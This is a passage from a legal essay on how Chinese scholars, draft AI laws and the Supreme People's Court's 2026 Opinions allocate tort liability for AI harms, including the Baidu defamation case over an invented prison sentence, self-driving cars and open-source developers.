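Under Xiong's scheme, a platform that receives a valid notice would have to label the disputed content and give users an effective way to contest the complaint. It would have to change the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, only where a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing material. Xiong rejects a general duty to adjust parameters in advance because developers cannot yet tell which training data led to a given output. A platform that steered users towards infringing prompts would count as having known about the infringement.

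In *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* ("Liability for generative AI's infringement of reputation"), Cheng Xiao (2026), a law professor at Tsinghua University, rejects the comparison with a hosting platform because a generative model composes text rather than passing on what somebody else wrote. Its developer also chose the data, had people label it, designed the algorithm and trained the model on human ratings of its answers. Cheng concludes that the output is the provider's own act, so the provider is liable for its own fault and cannot rely on the notice rule.

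Xiong and Cheng are both right about control, but at different levels, because a developer shapes what a model tends to produce without choosing any particular sentence. Cheng's argument is stronger for defamation, since the notice rule is designed for cases where a user has infringed someone's rights, and a user who asks an honest question hasn't. Xiong's reasoning fits copyright better, because users often ask for a protected character by name.

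### Who can show what happened inside the model

A false answer may come from poor labelling, from the model's tendency to invent facts, or from an outsider who planted bad data. The victim usually has only a screenshot, and the same question may get a different answer the next day.

Wu would deal with this through transparency duties and rules that make companies disclose evidence. Zheng would have courts presume causation, and Ning and Li would reverse the burden of proof on design. These solutions differ most when the records are inconclusive, because the victim then loses under disclosure rules, while the company loses under a reversed burden. If even the developer cannot explain an output, a reversed burden comes close to no-fault liability.

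Cheng's tests for negligence partly avoid the problem because outsiders can check some of them. A provider that breached a statutory duty aimed at accurate output would be negligent. If the chatbot searched the web, the provider would have done enough by giving a real, working link that supports the statement, even if the linked page was wrong. It would be negligent if the link was fake or the claim appeared nowhere online. When web search is off, Cheng would have courts consider how hard it is to eliminate invented facts. One drawback is that courts would be more lenient toward providers in the mode where Cheng expects more errors.

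### Whether liability should follow risk tiers

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and regulates the riskier ones more heavily. Some Chinese proposals apply this approach to compensation, with a stricter basis of liability for systems in higher tiers. Xu Rongling (2025) objects in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正* ("Conflicting logics of liability in AI tort legislation") that this confuses administrative law with tort law. The level of protection in tort law depends on which right was harmed, such as life, property or reputation, while risk tiers classify the technology before anyone has been hurt.

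Xu Rongling accepts that AI can cause severe harm that never reaches a court, and that the information needed to deal with it is costly. In Xu's view, tort suits handle such harm poorly, so regulators should protect the public interest while courts protect individual rights. Xu would add at most a broad clause to tort law for new kinds of risk.

Risk already affects liability in tort law, since the Civil Code imposes no-fault liability for some highly dangerous activities. But the legislature chose those activities with compensation in mind, whereas regulators draw up risk tiers to decide who needs testing and paperwork. A general chatbot might well be in a low tier and still ruin someone's career. The tiers could reasonably inform what counts as proper care, which is a more modest use than using them to decide whether liability requires fault.

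### The invented prison sentence

In September 2024 Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, found that Baidu's search suggestions linked Li's name with words such as "sentenced". Baidu's AI answers then falsely stated that Li had been sentenced to three years in prison, next to a photograph of Li in a lawyer's robe. Li sent a formal letter and complained repeatedly through hotlines, but the false claim never fully disappeared, according to Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) ("Attention on the 'first case of defamation by a large AI model'"). Li sued for deletion, an apology on Baidu's home page for eight months, 150,000 yuan for lost working time, and damages for distress.

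Baidu argued that such errors are unforeseeable accidents of an early technology, and that a neutral technical service should not be liable for them. Courts at two levels held Baidu liable for defamation. They found that Baidu was at fault and that the false text and photograph were certain to lower Li's reputation. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) notes that the appeal court did not impose strict liability.

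Li's case differs from Liang's in important ways. It concerned reputation, which is a protected right, and other people could see the answer. Li had also complained, so Baidu could hardly say that it did not know.

The court awarded Li no money because the technology was young and Baidu had taken some remedial steps. It did order an apology, according to the OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026). Xu Wei had also recommended low damages, but thought apologies unsuitable for careless errors. Xu Wei preferred sending corrections to the users who had seen the false answer, and warned that damages deter little when many people each suffer a small harm and few sue. By September 2026 Li had a written apology and suspected that the AI was now blocking Li's name, NetEase reported. Blocking the name could prevent more false answers, but it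 could also make it harder for potential clients to find Li, who is a lawyer.

It remains unclear how much care Baidu would have needed to take to avoid liability. Commenting on the Hangzhou judgment, Cheng read the duty to screen out prohibited content as a duty of result, so that a provider is at fault as soon as such content appears. The 2023 interim rules forbid infringing people's reputations, so a false report of a conviction could count as prohibited content. For defamation, Cheng's reading is effectively no-fault liability. In the March 2026 article, however, Cheng treats the statutory duties as duties of means, which a provider can fulfil even if the model still produces a falsehood.

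### A hypothetical: the job applicant's false conviction

Suppose a recruiter asks a general chatbot about an applicant called Chen, and the chatbot falsely answers that Chen was convicted of fraud. The recruiter believes this, withdraws a job offer and later tells Chen why. Chen sues the chatbot's provider for lost pay.

Under every rule, Chen has to prove what the chatbot answered and that Chen lost the job because of it, so the recruiter's evidence is essential. In Cheng's view, a false statement normally harms reputation only once a third person learns of it, so Chen would usually have no claim for harm to reputation if Chen had typed the question alone at home. The provider will probably reply that the recruiter could have checked the answer and so caused the loss. Xu Wei would exclude losses that a third party causes by using the output, but has in mind people who use it to do wrong,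 and this recruiter was misled.

| Rule | What else Chen must prove | What the provider must prove to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The provider failed to take proper care | Nothing, though it will want to show its precautions |
| Presumed fault | The provider infringed as a processor of personal information | It took proper care |
| Product liability, current law | The chatbot is a product and was defective | A statutory defence, such as an undiscoverable defect |
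| Product liability, Ning and Li's proposal | The chatbot is a product and its design caused the harm | The design was not defective or did not cause the harm, or a narrow statutory defence applies |
| Notice rule | The provider received a valid notice, or knew or should have known already | It took the necessary measures in time |

Under fault liability, a provider that gave clear warnings and took the usual technical measures would probably win, unless the court treated a false claim of a conviction as prohibited content. Under presumed fault, Chen would win if the records did not show whether those measures were working that day.

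Product liability looks the most favorable to claimants, but Chen may recover nothing under current law, because a false statement that makes someone lose a job hardly fits the statutory definition of a defect.

Chen can have the false answer stopped because, as Cheng points out, a claim to end an infringement of reputation needs no proof of fault or damage (Article 995). But Chen cannot claim compensation for the first job under the notice rule, because it was lost before Chen knew there was anything to report. Chen can claim for a second lost job if the chatbot repeats the story to another employer after the provider has ignored a valid notice.

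## What the draft AI laws and the Supreme People's Court adopted

The two main drafts of an AI law written by scholars both put responsibility on people and organisations. The older one, by a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Article 7 would make those who develop, provide or use AI each responsible for their own activities. Article 4 would require that humans can always supervise and control AI. That requirement leaves little room for recognising AI as an electronic person, because supporters justify that status by AI's independence.

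### Duties in the two drafts

The Academy's group sorts AI by risk to decide what needs a permit. A state AI body would keep a "negative list" of products and services, chosen for their economic importance and for the harm that could follow if someone attacked or misused them. A company would need a permit to develop or provide anything on the list, but would only need to make a filing for everything else (Article 23).

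Some of the other duties could help a victim in court. Article 33 would make developers and providers test for security before release and keep records that let them trace an accident to its cause. If an incident revealed a problem from the development stage, Article 34 would make the developer warn other providers and suspend the product until it fixed the problem. A victim who had to prove fault could point to a missed test or a late warning, which is much easier than explaining what went wrong inside a model.

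Zhang and Yang published their rival draft with five colleagues in March 2024. Its Article 7 makes developers, providers and users bear "corresponding" legal liability for their activities. This principle alone does not establish what a victim has to prove.

This second draft focuses more on information. Providers would have to tell users about a system's limits and risks (Article 33), and anyone whose rights an AI system may significantly affect could ask the provider for an explanation (Article 35). Chen, the job applicant whose conviction the chatbot invented, could ask for one without having used the chatbot. But an explanation would not compensate Chen for any harm, and the provider may not know why its model produced the false statement.

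Article 26 encourages developers and providers to buy insurance, including cover for harm to third parties. Wang Liming and Shi had both wanted compulsory insurance. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer with few assets could go uninsured, even though its victims would need the insurance most.

One of the seven drafters, Zheng Zhifeng, also wrote the 2024 journal article on product liability. The other six did not necessarily share Zheng's views on defects or causation.

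### The rank of the 2026 Opinions

The Supreme People's Court's Opinions on AI disputes, *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), have 24 articles and took effect the day the Court published them. Their file number, 法发〔2026〕10号, belongs to the Court's series of general judicial documents. The Court issues formal judicial interpretations, which have binding legal force, in a separate series marked 法释.

A member of the adjudication committee, the Court's highest decision-making body, called the Opinions a "normative document" (规范性文件). Jiang Peishan (2026) reports this in *技术不是“免责牌”* ("Technology is no 'exemption card'"), an account of the drafting published in the Court's newspaper.

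### Fault as the default

Article 3 of the Opinions keeps the Civil Code's default of fault liability. The new part is a list of matters for judges to consider when deciding whether someone was at fault:

- how people were using the AI, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do;
- what developers and providers did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

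The reference to technical possibility is close to Wang Liming's "existing level of technology" test. But the Court did not rank the factors, and some could count for either side. A provider has less control over a highly autonomous system, which suggests less fault, but releasing a system that nobody can control may itself be careless.

Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writes in *规则转译* ("Translating the rules") that high-risk uses such as medical and financial AI services carry a higher duty of care, but the basis of liability stays the same. If so, the Court did not let regulators' risk tiers determine when liability requires fault, an approach Xu Rongling had objected to.

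The Court also addressed the victim's lack of evidence. Sun Haoliang explains that judges may collect or preserve evidence that a party cannot get, and that if whoever controls electronic data refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court may presume the other side's claim to be true. This presumption helps a victim when a company hides its logs, but not when the company hands over complete logs that no expert can interpret. The reversed burden of proof that Ning and Li proposed for design defects would help in both cases.

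The Court requires more of developers in copyright cases. The claimant must first show, for example, that the AI generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the claimant's work. A developer who denies infringement must then prove where its training data came from and how it trained and ran the model, as Sun Mantao (2026) reports for Guangming Online in *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* ("How much room for error does open-source innovation get?").

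### The notice rule for generative AI

Article 7 of the Opinions covers content that a model generates automatically and that infringes someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. A provider that receives a notice and does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the model from generating the content, is liable for the harm. If a user maliciously induced the model to produce the content, the user is liable, and the victim can also claim from the provider if it failed to act on a notice.

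The Court had to adapt the rule because a model has no stored page to delete. Sun Haoliang notes that a notice no longer has to include a web address, and that the provider can comply by blocking the prompts that produce the content. Blocking a prompt is a crude remedy because people can ask the same question in many ways.

According to Jiang, the drafting group reasoned that torts by generative AI closely resemble ordinary online torts, so courts could apply the notice rule by analogy. Cheng had argued instead that a model's output is the provider's own act. Article 7 applies the rule to personality rights, where it seems to fit less well than in copyright, the only field for which Xiong had defended it. For copyright, the Court instead listed factors such as the source of the training data, each party's involvement, the precautions taken and the profits made, as Liu Xinyuan (2026) summarises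 in *以人为本智能向善* ("People first, AI for good").

A provider's liability before the victim complains is less clear. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University and another drafter of the 2024 scholars' draft, told Sun Mantao that a provider is liable under Article 7 only when it fails to take timely measures. The article does open with an instruction to judges to be cautious about finding providers liable, but it does not contain the word "only", and Article 3 still makes careless defendants liable in general.

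The adjudication committee did not want providers to ignore obvious infringements. Jiang reports that the committee would not rule out Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which can apply without a notice. However, that article covers infringements by users, and the recruiter who asked about Chen did not infringe anything. Judges would have to extend it to cover a falsehood that the model invented. Chen's claim for the first lost job therefore depends on whether judges adopt Zhao Jingwu's reading or let Chen prove carelessness under Article 3.

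### AI products

The Opinions define AI products and set out rules for finding a defect in them. Sun Haoliang says that AI in a physical object, such as a self-driving car, falls under product liability because it acts directly on people and property, while generative AI falls under fault liability because it mainly produces information.

Zheng had argued that a product need not be tangible. Sun Haoliang's dividing line is easier to apply but produces odd results. Suppose a hospital uses the same dosing software in a bedside pump and on a web page, and each leads to a patient receiving too much of a drug. Only the patient whose nurse followed the web page would have to prove carelessness, even though the software error was the same in both cases.

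To decide whether an AI product is defective, judges consider its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself, and how far the user controls it. Zheng had listed the product's instructions, the influence of other products, self-learning, and upgrades. The clearest overlap is self-learning. A system that learns after sale may develop dangerous behaviour later, and Zheng wanted judges to take this into account when applying the defence that the defect did not exist at the time of release.

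### Self-driving and driver-assistance cars

The Court distinguishes self-driving cars from cars with driver assistance, where a human has to watch the road throughout. People harmed by either kind can claim under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, and if a defect caused the accident, they can claim from the producer or seller.

Most current cases involve driver assistance, where a defect may combine with a driver's carelessness. The victim can then claim from both the driver and the producer or seller in the same case, under Article 1172 of the Civil Code. Each pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if the court cannot determine the shares, as Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University explains in the state television programme *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (央视新闻, 2026).

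If an accident causes 900,000 yuan of harm and the court holds the driver one-third responsible, the driver owes 300,000 yuan and the manufacturer 600,000. If the court cannot work out the shares, each owes 450,000. Article 1172 does not make either liable for the other's share, so if the driver has no money or insurance, the victim in the first case loses 300,000 yuan even though the manufacturer could easily pay it.

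Liu Xi (2026), in the National Business Daily article *“临危甩锅”成历史！* ("Last-second blame-shifting is history!"), suggests that the rule may end a familiar problem in which the assistance system switches itself off one second before a crash and leaves the driver with the blame. This seems too optimistic, because the claimant still has to show a defect, and a manufacturer will argue that the system is designed to hand back control in an emergency.

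Access to data may help more. A court can require manufacturers, sellers and operators to supply true and complete records of what the system did. Ji Xuehong, a car industry researcher whom Liu quotes, would also put more of the burden of proof on carmakers, because they hold the information. Buyers have a separate claim if a company's advertising misleads them about how automated a car is and this harms their interests as consumers.

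The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would penalize manufacturers and importers only for traffic violations that occur while the self-driving function is on. The rules for ordinary cars would apply when the function is off and to cars that only have driver assistance. Liu discusses the draft alongside a criminal case that the Court published as guidance in February 2026, in which a driver who had switched on driver assistance was still legally the driver.

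The penalty rule and the compensation rule depend on different facts. If a car runs a red light while driving itself and hits a pedestrian, the manufacturer would bear the penalty simply because the system was on. To win compensation from the manufacturer under product liability, the pedestrian would also have to prove a defect, although running the red light would be good evidence of one.

### Open-source developers

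Developers who release AI software for others to use and modify often have no contact with the people it harms. The 2024 scholars' draft would encourage these developers to allocate responsibility by agreement (Article 19). Such an agreement can work between a developer and a company that adopts the software, but it cannot remove the claim of an injured person who never agreed to it.

The Court's rule covers such claims. In general, judges should consider the type of licence, its restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed, and should relieve open-source developers of liability where appropriate. In particular, a court may find a developer not liable if the developer provided some of the code modules for AI software free and open-source, and publicly explained what the modules do and their security risks.

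The lawyer You Yunting (2026) quotes the article in full in *最高院出台新规* ("New rules from the Supreme People's Court") and doubts that the main Chinese models meet its conditions. You Yunting checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B and found only standard disclaimers, with nothing about functions or risks. However, the rule requires a public explanation without saying that it must be in the licence, so a technical report or a model's download page might be enough. The phrase "some of the code modules" (部分代码模块) is a more serious difficulty for these developers, because it may not cover the release of a complete trained model.

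Shen told 央视新闻 that the exemption makes sense because the software is free and its developer cannot control what others later do with it. This position lies between that of Zheng, who saw no need for a separate open-source defence, and that of Wu, who would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems. The Court ties the exemption to disclosure, which at least gives developers a reason to warn people.

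### What the Court left open

The Court deliberately left open whether AI-generated content can have copyright and whether training a model on protected works is fair use. Jiang reports that the drafting group thought AI was at too early a stage and judges had too little experience with these questions. The Court plans to guide lower courts through reference cases and an internal question-and-answer service until there is more agreement.

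Article 24 of Zhang and Yang's draft would let a developer train on copyrighted data without permission or payment if the purpose differed from the original one and the use did not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would have to identify the source prominently.

### Evidence of scholars' influence

The Court set up its drafting group in 2025. According to Jiang, the group studied past cases and foreign law, and consulted lower courts, industry representatives, government departments and academic experts. Jiang does not name the academics or attribute any article to them. Jiang traces changes only to the Court's adjudication committee, which asked for protection of dead people's names and likenesses and for a stronger message on crime.

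Some of the agreement between the articles and the Opinions is weak evidence that the articles influenced the Court. Wang Liming favoured fault liability, but that is the default under the Civil Code, and the Court could hardly have chosen another. Zhao Jingwu praised the open-source rule only after the Court had published it.

Outside influence is more plausible for the open-source exemption because no article of the Civil Code required it. But AI companies had an obvious interest in the exemption, and the Court also consulted the industry. The Court also departed on this point from Zheng, who had worked on a draft AI law. Influence on the notice rule is just as hard to establish, since the Court rejected Cheng's view and applied Xiong's preferred rule to a different kind of right.

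### Whether and when to pass an AI law

China still had no AI law when Sun Haoliang wrote on 30 September 2026. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, had called for faster progress on one, according to *人工智能月刊* ("AI Monthly") by the law firm Merits & Tree (2026). The national plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for work on how to divide rights and responsibilities among developers, operators and users. Neither set a date, nor did the legislature's work plan for the year.

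Scholars disagree about how much to legislate now. Zheng wanted lawmakers to start on the AI law and the revision of the Product Quality Law at the same time, so that safety duties and liability rules would fit together. Sun Haoliang prefers to let courts build up experience on disputed questions before general rules are drawn from it, because rules made too early may become rigid. Shen told 央视新闻 that the biggest argument during the drafting of the Opinions was over whether making rules would hold back the industry, and replied that companies can develop faster once the rules are clear.

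The gradual approach suits questions that judges can work out case by case, such as how prominent a warning should be. It cannot settle whether a careful provider should pay for harm that its chatbot causes, because only the legislature can extend presumed fault or no-fault liability to AI services that existing law does not already cover.
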